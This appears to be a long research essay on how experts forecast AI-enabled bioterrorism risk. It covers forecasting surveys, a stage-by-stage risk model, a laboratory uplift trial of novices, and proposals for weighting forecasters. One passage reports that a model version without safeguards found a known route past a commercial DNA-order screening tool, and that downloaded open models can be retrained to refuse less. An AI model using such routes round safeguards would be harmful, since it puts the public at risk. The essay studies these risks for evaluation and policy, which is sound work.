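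The later survey suggests that specialists did not all move to 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute first heard about the trial behind it in August 2025, when o3's result was already public, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. Because the samples differed, this can't show that anyone failed to revise their forecast as they had said they would. However, participants in the 2023 project had misjudged what would change their minds, and it wouldn't be surprising if biologists did too. An organiser could find out by asking the same people the baseline question again as soon as a condition comes true.

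### What a high score stands for

By late 2026 the leading models scored well above the level that had surprised the panel. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and became the second model in SecureBio's evaluations, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a June score of about 54% for GPT-5.5's successor, and Anthropic reported 58% for its September model.

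Those scores mean more than the same percentages would on an ordinary multiple-choice test. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely earns credit. The format may be one reason the test has stayed useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though the Virology Capabilities Test was an exception at the time.

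High test scores may not indicate an ability to do harm, but the survey's participants seem to have given them a lot of weight. The median forecast was 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on a test, but only 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The second scenario would seem more worrying, since it describes what people can do in a laboratory. The difference is small, and some experts may have reasoned that ordinary influenza is less dangerous than what a virologist with an expert AI could attempt. Still, many participants probably treated a high score as a sign of practical help that nobody had yet demonstrated.

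A small trial from November 2026 shows that a model can score well on a virology test while most of its users fail at a virology task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Beam scored 52% on the questions without images in a revised version of the virology test, where experts scored 21.1%. The company then gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a demanding virology task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had scored 50.5%. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

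Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no participants worked with the internet alone and 20 people are too few to rule out occasional successes. The person who scored 56 is arguably the most important result, since a single capable user could cause harm. But the scores of zero show that most novices could not use a model with an expert-level test score to produce a usable plan in an afternoon, let alone do the lab work. The 2025 survey's virology scenario leaves out both the planning and the lab work.

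### Safeguards and open models

The survey's most encouraging result concerned safeguards. The institute asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to suppose that two safeguards were in place. First, developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

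In the 50% scenario, the two protections together reduced the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing nearly 90% of the 0.95-point rise above the baseline. They also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario. These are opinions about policies that nobody had tried together, from a panel that had misjudged the technology, so they deserve no more trust than the estimates of the danger. They do suggest that worried experts need not favour a halt to AI development, because many of them apparently thought ordinary regulation could remove most of the added risk.

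But the first protection no longer holds. Of the thirteen open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison, the best scored 56.4% on the virology questions without images, far above the experts' 21.1%. These scores show that anyone with suitable computers can get expert-level answers. They don't show how close open models are to proprietary ones, because text-only scores can't be compared with scores on the full test. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests that a model ought to refuse, Beam refused 64.6%, and ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. People who download a model can also retrain it to refuse less.

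Proprietary models are not uniformly strict either. In the same kind of test, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refused over 90%. In another test, a version of the model without safeguards usually found a known way past one commercial tool for screening DNA orders. The method would be inconvenient in practice, and the version with safeguards refused the task. But an expert who thought in 2025 that screening would stop nearly everyone might now be less sure.

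A government that can't recall open models would want to know how much of the drop to 0.4% came from screening alone. One expert might think that screening keeps most attackers from getting materials, and another that few attackers would get useful answers from a well-protected model. Both could answer 0.4%, but only the first would keep that estimate once anyone could download a capable model. To distinguish these views, an organiser has to ask about each step from intending an attack to causing an epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds its estimate this way.

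## A stage-by-stage model of attacks by lone individuals

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* to work out what AI test results imply about the yearly risk of an attack. The report covers only attacks in which one person, or a group of up to five acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti had co-written the 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and used its answers as evidence alongside past cases, comparisons with other crimes and interviews with experts.

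### Six quantities

Righetti estimated six quantities and multiplied them:

- the number of people with enough education and money to make an attempt possible
- the share of them with the necessary skill
- the share of those whom nobody would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Most of the estimates differ between three groups with different levels of education. The most educated group is the smallest, but its members are the most likely to succeed.

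There are good data on the number of people and on deaths in past epidemics, but very little on how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti counted about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, or 0.01 per million people a year. Known plots against American presidents amount to about 0.1 per million. The survey's participants gave far higher figures, from 1 to 100 per million for the most highly trained group. Righetti suspected that some of them had misread the question, and settled on 0.3 per million for that group and 0.03 for science graduates. Trusting the survey more than the comparisons would at least double the estimate of current risk.

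With these inputs, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposed that AI had crossed two capability thresholds and that nobody had added safeguards. AI crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points. It crosses the second if a panel of national security judges rates plans that graduates write with its help as "satisfactory". The yearly chance then rises to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

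The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the added people belong to groups that Righetti considered less likely to try. Righetti also doubled the share of the two less trained groups who would try, reasoning that more people attempt something if they expect to succeed. Part of the increase in risk comes from this assumption, which no AI test can check.

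Such links between quantities can matter more than the quantities themselves. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates with the skill, to about 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would try, to one per million, left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both took them above 100,000.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Righetti calculated the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from the range for each quantity, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this 100,000 times. The final range covers the central 90% of the results.

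Multiplying the ends of the ranges would exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose three quantities each have a 90% range from a tenth of the best estimate to ten times it. Multiplying the three upper ends gives 1,000 times the best estimate of their product, but independent quantities are seldom all high at once. If their logarithms follow bell curves, the simulated range extends only to about 54 times the best estimate. If the three tend to be high or low together, the upper end moves closer to 1,000 times.

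Righetti didn't build such links into the simulation, but used judgement to adjust one estimate for them. People with the skill to succeed are probably more capable and determined than average, and so harder to stop. But the report gives three different figures for the share of science graduates whom nobody would stop (26%, 33% and 50%), and its summary table labels this as the share who would be stopped. Readers can catch these errors only because the report prints its inputs.

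The expected deaths of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results, but a decision-maker weighing harms against costs needs the mean. If the logarithms of the results follow a bell curve, the reported ranges imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000. Righetti valued the increase of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. At the same value per life, the difference between the means comes to over $400 billion a year.

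### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Righetti chose experts whose publications showed different views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers were advised to spend about five hours. They read a draft, gave a range for each quantity, saw the overall estimate calculated from their answers, and then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the calculated one. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

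The table shows the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance, both thresholds crossed | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
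| Expected deaths a year, both thresholds crossed | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti considered the reviewers' medians similar to the report's own, but the reviewers had read the report's estimates before giving theirs, so the similarity is weak support. The reviewers' median for expected deaths rose by only 2,000 with AI, compared with Righetti's 12,000. That 2,000 is the difference between two medians, so it may not match any individual reviewer's estimate of the increase, and there were only six reviewers. Righetti still concluded that crossing both thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though on the reviewers' medians this would be a borderline case.

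The medians also do not show how widely the reviewers disagreed. For several quantities, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Typical ranges widened along the chain, from a factor of about 10 for the number of people to 100 for the yearly chance and 1,000 for deaths.

The reviewers disagreed about who would try an attack. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to extremism, and two argued the opposite. Three considered raising the share who would try in the AI scenario but left it unchanged, one of them because the change seemed "too speculative". Five reviewers doubted that the share whom nobody would stop was a useful quantity to estimate, and one reviewer called it "too intertwined" with skill to judge separately.

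### What splitting the question achieves

Splitting a probability into parts lets people answer the questions they know something about. A virologist can estimate how many people have a skill without having a view on terrorists' motives. Splitting also shows where experts disagree. In the invented panel, the sceptics' estimate of 0.01% and the worried experts' estimate of 2% differ by a factor of 200. The two groups might agree on everything except how many people would try, or they might differ by a factor of about six on each of three quantities, including skill. A laboratory trial could narrow the second disagreement by testing skill, but it couldn't show how many people would try.

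Finding where experts disagree doesn't resolve the disagreement, though. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

The method can also bias the answer. Righetti warned reviewers that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to produce low numbers, because people forget that anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones. Five stages with a 50% chance each give a 3% chance of passing them all. If the first stage still has a 50% chance, but everyone who passes it is capable enough to have an 80% chance at each of the other four, the overall chance is 20%.

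Errors in the same direction also compound. Someone who sets each of five quantities twice as high as it should be gets a result 32 times too high. This is a realistic worry when one author sets all the inputs, or when a reviewer's general view of how fragile the world is influences every answer.

The calculation also leaves out laboratory accidents and attacks by states and larger groups. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that cross the thresholds. That is reasonable only if the estimates for lone attackers are roughly right. If far fewer people would attempt an attack than Righetti assumed, the figure could exceed the true total.

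A figure such as 0.15% also looks more precise than it is, because its range spans a factor of 70. The relative increase is somewhat better supported than the absolute risk, because much of the uncertainty affects the estimates both with and without AI. For example, if very few people would ever try, the risk is low in both cases. The medians rise by a factor of seven for Righetti, six for all the reviewers and three for the experts alone. These increases assume that AI crosses both thresholds, and they don't show whether it has.

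### Attackers who adapt

An older dispute concerned whether this kind of calculation suits terrorism at all. The US Department of Homeland Security based its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment on event trees, diagrams that branch at each step of an attack and give each branch a probability. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and objected, in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, that event trees alone could not represent intelligent adversaries.

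Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack or a natural hazard, and that expected losses are therefore a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can react to a risk assessment. An attacker might avoid the method defenders consider most likely, making their ranking wrong, or choose the one they consider most likely to succeed, making it correct.

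Keeping the estimates secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can learn things that defenders don't know. In an invented example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender expects B and can either cut deaths from B to 100,000 or split the budget and cut deaths from either plan to 200,000. Suppose the attacker finds out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that limit the worst expected loss across all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows.

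They also show that averages can mislead. In another invented example, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, yet B works better for both skilled attackers (91% against 50%) and unskilled ones (10% against 5%). A has the higher average because skilled attackers nearly always choose it. Righetti's three education groups offer some protection against this error, but people within each group still differ greatly in skill and intent.

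Brown and Cox's objections are strongest when someone uses a risk estimate to choose between defences. A government that relied on Righetti's calculation to value one safeguard would overstate the benefit if blocked attackers switched to another route. The objections matter less for deciding whether AI could add enough risk to deserve attention, although attackers' choices affect that too. Righetti makes a rough attempt to allow for those choices by assuming that more people would try if AI made success more likely.

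### Linking test scores to risk in cybersecurity

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, uses similar methods to estimate how AI affects the risk of cyberattacks. Its nine risk models combine the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage. Nine experts estimated how each quantity in one of these models would change as AI solved harder test problems. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities, partly because a probability of 25% can rise at most fourfold, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

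The method takes a lot of experts' time. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, such models often contain tens of quantities, and experts must estimate each one at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models as simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but they often predicted smaller increases in the other quantities and expressed less uncertainty. The team advised against using its exact figures for decisions, but hoped that publishing them would help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

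An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), had already located one such disagreement. It asked cybersecurity experts about a single step of an attack, which criminals without AI had a 25% chance of completing. The experts saw five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each, estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The estimates were 30–35% for the AI systems of the time and 40–65% for one that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the task.

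The experts worked in two groups, and each settled on its own interpretation of the puzzles. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of a real attack. On the fourth puzzle, discussion brought people closer to their own group and widened the gap between the groups, as the first group's average estimate rose from 52% to 58% while the second's stayed near 33%.

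The groups disagreed about what success on a puzzle implies, so more puzzles would not have settled the dispute. Murray and colleagues recommended tests closer to the real task, such as trials that measure how much AI helps people do it.

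## Forecasts scored against a laboratory trial

The largest trial of this kind in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters to predict them and to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Although nobody could check the risk estimates, the trial's results could be used to score the same people's predictions about AI and laboratory work.

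### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. They worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions, with all the equipment and materials they needed but almost no instructions. The AI models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

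Three of the five tasks, called "core" tasks, together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three. Five people with only the internet did so, as did four with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
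|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant, with 80% of those with AI succeeding compared with 63% of those without. Similar numbers of people dropped out of both groups, so dropouts probably don't explain the difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

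With so few people completing all three core tasks, one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

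The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for these users and these models, but a modest one is quite plausible. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who gives up early misses all the later steps, so an early lead tends to last.

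The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. The success rates are therefore too high as estimates of what a novice could do alone. The measured effect of AI could be too low, because many participants may not have known how to get the most from the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

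### Old models and a second look at the transcripts

All the models in the trial date from August 2025 or earlier. Companies launched four new leading models during the trial, according to an essay by one of the trial's co-authors (METR, 2026). Participants could use two of these, but the first arrived only about two weeks before the end. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the trial can't show how much they would help.

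From the start, some people took the trial's result as confirmation that practical skill is the main barrier, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to find out which was right by reading the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a planning step in the DNA task that required only a computer.

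The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of them had a workable plan, partly because the models had given wrong advice. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. A lack of practical skill had therefore stopped fewer people than it first appeared. The 29 may have been more able than the others, who might have failed at the bench even with a good plan. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, at least on the DNA task. It is weaker evidence about all three core tasks together, because a better plan doesn't help someone whose cells have died.

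A newer result on that scale would be more useful than a second analysis of the old one, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on Active Site's trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. Findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute point the other way, though the trial doesn't contradict them. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. The institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, and a few of Active Site's novices also succeeded in the laboratory with AI, as did a few without it.

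METR recommends running such a trial about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the development cost of some of the leading biology tests. Staff were harder to find than money, because it took four people more than a year.

### What 77 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for the main outcome, along with the rates the trial's planners had assumed. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

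| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group of forecasters expected far too many people to succeed with AI. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. The interval for the internet group is about 2% to 15%, which includes the superforecasters' forecast for that group but not the virologists'. The forecasting groups also expected AI to raise the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the data make a gain of more than about 7 points unlikely.

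The interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates extends to 2.62, above every forecast in the table, so the trial can't show that anyone was wrong to expect AI to double a novice's chances. The virologists, whose forecasts of both success rates were the furthest from the results, implied a ratio of 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks. The forecast ratios come from group medians and may not match any one person's view, but they show that the ranking of forecasters depends on whether the organiser scores the success rates or the ratio between them.

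The virologists were surprisingly optimistic about novices. They thought that almost a third of beginners would manage the work with only a search engine, although sceptics often argue that anyone who has worked in a laboratory knows how hard it is. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how often they failed at first. The trial's planners were also too optimistic, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests.

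The evidence that the groups really differed is weak. The institute compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, and the superforecasters' with all the experts', for both success rates. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for people with AI (p = 0.065). For the superforecasters, the p-values were 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without. These were t-tests, which compare means, so a few extreme answers could hide a real difference between typical members. The institute also redrew the sample many times at random, and the three groups' medians kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. That makes the order more likely than not but is well short of the usual 95% standard.

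### What happened to the epidemic estimates

Forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

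The individual changes are better evidence of a shift than the medians are. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the first survey's median for all 77 people as 0.3% in its main text but 0.2% in a footnote, and the two figures differ by as much as the median fell. If people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as the observed 26 to nine would occur only about six times in a thousand.

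A small fall was reasonable, since novices with AI are only one possible source of an epidemic. The forecasters' conditional answers suggest how much of the risk they attributed to novices. They estimated the yearly risk given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded compared with 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore went with roughly a doubling of the risk. The three estimates lie almost on a straight line, and extending it down to no successes gives a risk of about 0.2%. By this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the risk at the 5% success rate does not depend on whether novices can do the work.

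The answer for 50% is also close to the 1.25% that a different sample gave in the earlier survey if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The two conditions differ, but most forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate with success at making influenza. The similar answers suggest that specialists have a fairly stable view of how much novice skill matters, though that view may or may not be right.

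The conditional answers don't fit the unconditional ones well. The answers for all the possible results should average to the overall forecast, yet the median was 0.3% even for the least worrying result, no lower than the overall median in either survey. Separate medians don't prove that any individual was inconsistent, but imagining a particular result may have led people to give higher figures. An organiser could check this by showing each person their own set of answers.

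After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters also predicted the results of repeated trials, expecting 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters may have overcorrected. Older models had surprised them, and they now expected newer ones to add very little. They made these forecasts before SecureBio and RAND reported that some of the mistakes had disappeared.

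### Learning or conformity

The epidemic estimates also moved closer together. The middle half of them ran from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, and the institute reports that the range was notably narrower in the second. It attributes this to the trial's result and to seeing other people's forecasts, but everyone received both at once, so the survey can't separate their effects.

Seeing the same evidence does not necessarily bring people's estimates closer together. If everyone had cut their estimate by a third, the range would have run from 0.0033% to 0.67%, and the upper end would still have been 200 times the lower. But the trial should have affected people unequally. Someone at 1% who had expected a quarter of novices with AI to succeed had reason to lower their estimate a lot, while someone at 0.005% who had expected novices to fail had no reason to change theirs. If people were learning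 from the trial, the range would therefore have narrowed mostly from the top, whereas conforming to one another would have pulled in both ends.

Some of the nine people who raised their estimates may have expected even fewer successes than the trial produced, so the result gave them a reason to worry more. Others may have noticed that their estimates were far below everyone else's and moved towards the middle. Comparing the nine people's trial forecasts with their first estimates of the risk would help to distinguish these explanations. The range could also have narrowed because many of the 12 people who didn't return held extreme views.

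Two observations suggest that the forecasters were learning rather than just giving way to one another. They changed their views on whether novices could make a virus much more than their views on an epidemic, as expected, since the trial bore directly on the first question. Karger and colleagues also found in the 2022 tournament that seeing other people's numbers does not always produce agreement. But the tournament's participants debated in rival groups about the distant future, and people may give way more easily on a survey about 2028.

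Moving towards other people's estimates can also be sensible, since a well-informed colleague's forecast is evidence, but the later answers are then no longer independent. If 40 people settle near 0.2% after seeing a median of 0.3%, their agreement supports 0.2% much less than 40 separate judgements would. The first survey's wide range shows better than the later answers how little the forecasters knew in common.

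### A first test of weighting by accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute scored each forecaster on 12 questions whose answers were known from the trial. Its scoring rule rewards ranges that are both accurate and narrow, as the weighting formulas in the air pollution studies do. It then compared the best-scoring fifth, 15 people, with the full panel. Using only those 15 is a crude form of performance weighting that gives them equal weight and everyone else none.

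| Estimated chance of the outbreak in 2028 | All forecasters | Best-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Median before the result | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Middle half before the result | 0.005–1% | 0.01–0.725% |
| Median after the result | 0.2% | 0.10% |

Selecting the best forecasters reduced the first median by 40%, from 0.3% to 0.18%, which is small compared with the disagreement between individuals. Even among the 15, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for their median covers about the same range, so the reduction could easily be chance. The institute tried other cut-offs and acknowledges that choosing the top fifth was arbitrary.

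Weighting by score would have changed the panel's make-up more than its estimate. The best-scoring fifth contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy had been unrelated to profession, the chance of finding no virologist among the 15 would have been about 1.5%. This suggests more strongly than the t-tests did that the virologists forecast less well, though anyone who looks for patterns after seeing the scores will find some by chance. Weighting would also have left the panel without the people who know most about handling viruses, because they had misjudged how well beginners would do.

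All 12 questions were also about one trial, so the scores provide much less information about general forecasting skill than 12 independent results would. Someone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them for the same reason. If the tasks had turned out easier than the planners thought, much of the ranking might have been reversed.

The choice of seed questions matters even more because the forecasters' errors ran in different directions. In this trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. On test scores, forecasters had underestimated AI, both in the 2022 tournament and in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, where most people thought AI would not match the best virologists until after 2030. It did so by April 2025. Someone who doubts most claims about AI would tend to do well on questions about the trial and badly on questions about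 test scores.

Suppose a sceptic puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.01% and a worried expert puts it at 2%. Before the trial, the sceptic gives a 20% chance that more than 10% of novices with AI will complete the core tasks, and the worried expert gives 70%. They also give 5% and 30% chances, respectively, that AI will match the best virologists by April 2025. A simple rule is to weight each forecaster in proportion to the probability they assigned to what happened. In the trial, 10% or fewer completed the core tasks, an outcome to which the sceptic had assigned 80% and the worried expert 30%.

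| Seed question | Sceptic's weight | Worried expert's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 73% | 27% | 0.55% |
| The virology test | 14% | 86% | 1.72% |
| Both | 31% | 69% | 1.39% |

The combined estimate more than triples when the organiser replaces one reasonable seed question with the other. Using both kinds doesn't remove the problem, because the organiser still has to decide how many of each to include. The real surveys used different samples, so they don't show how many people would change places in this way, but their errors give strong reason to expect that some would.

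The trial is closer than a test score to the work an attacker would have to do, so forecasts of its results better show whether someone understands what novices can achieve. But the risk in 2028 depends on future models, and someone who was badly wrong about the pace of AI progress may also be wrong about what those models can do. An organiser could use trial questions to weight estimates of laboratory success and test-score questions to weight forecasts of AI progress.

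## A panel design for biologists and AI researchers

Scoring forecasts of AI progress separately from forecasts of laboratory work makes most sense if the organiser also divides the main questions between different people. AI researchers can estimate how soon a capability will arrive, and biologists can estimate how much it would change the risk of an epidemic. The table gives a procedure based on this division, with the support for each step. Researchers have tested some of the steps on other subjects, but the combination is a proposal, so the organiser should try it first on questions that will resolve within a year.

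| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the outcome, date, model access and safeguards | Standard practice for clear wording; the AI details are a proposal |
| 2. Recruit across disciplines and positions, and have members declare interests | Evidence for mixed groups and against relying on credentials; balancing the camps is a proposal |
| 3. Give AI researchers the capability question and biologists the consequences | Proposal |
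| 4. Score everyone on seed questions from both fields | Evidence for scoring in general; using both fields is a proposal |
| 5. Hold a facilitated discussion | Evidence of modest gains, without control groups |
| 6. Take private final estimates | Evidence from the same studies |
| 7. Publish several pooled results | Proposal |

### The question and the people

The organiser can start with an outcome that others have used, such as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in a stated year. Readers can then compare the answers with those from the 2025 survey.

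The question must also say which AI systems people can use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on choosing and running specialised biology software. With the proprietary models, refusals or filters often blocked tasks that looked risky. An expert who pictures a model with these restrictions will give a lower estimate than one who pictures an unrestricted model on someone's own computer, even if they agree about the biology.

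The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents and biology software may together create risks that testers would miss by examining each alone. It also treats non-experts and experts as separate groups of possible attackers. An organiser should therefore say whether the AI system comes with biology software, and ask about novices and trained scientists separately.

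Distinguishing two levels of access, two levels of safeguards and two kinds of attacker produces eight versions of every question. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, but they know of no study that measured how accuracy changes with the number of questions. It would be sensible to limit each question to the two or three versions that match policies a government is considering.

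Fame and seniority are poor grounds for choosing the panel. Hanea and colleagues cite research in which neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlated with the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. They report that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average. That advice is about accuracy, but the mix of people on a divided panel can determine the median. One solution is to recruit eight to ten people from each discipline, with equal numbers who have publicly argued for high and low estimates and a few who have taken no position.

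Members would also declare their employers, their funding, and any product or research that new restrictions would affect. Those with an interest would include an AI company's employee and a virologist whose experiments might lose approval. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who know the subject, so the organiser should publish the declarations and show whether the estimates differ according to members' interests.

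### Dividing and scoring the work

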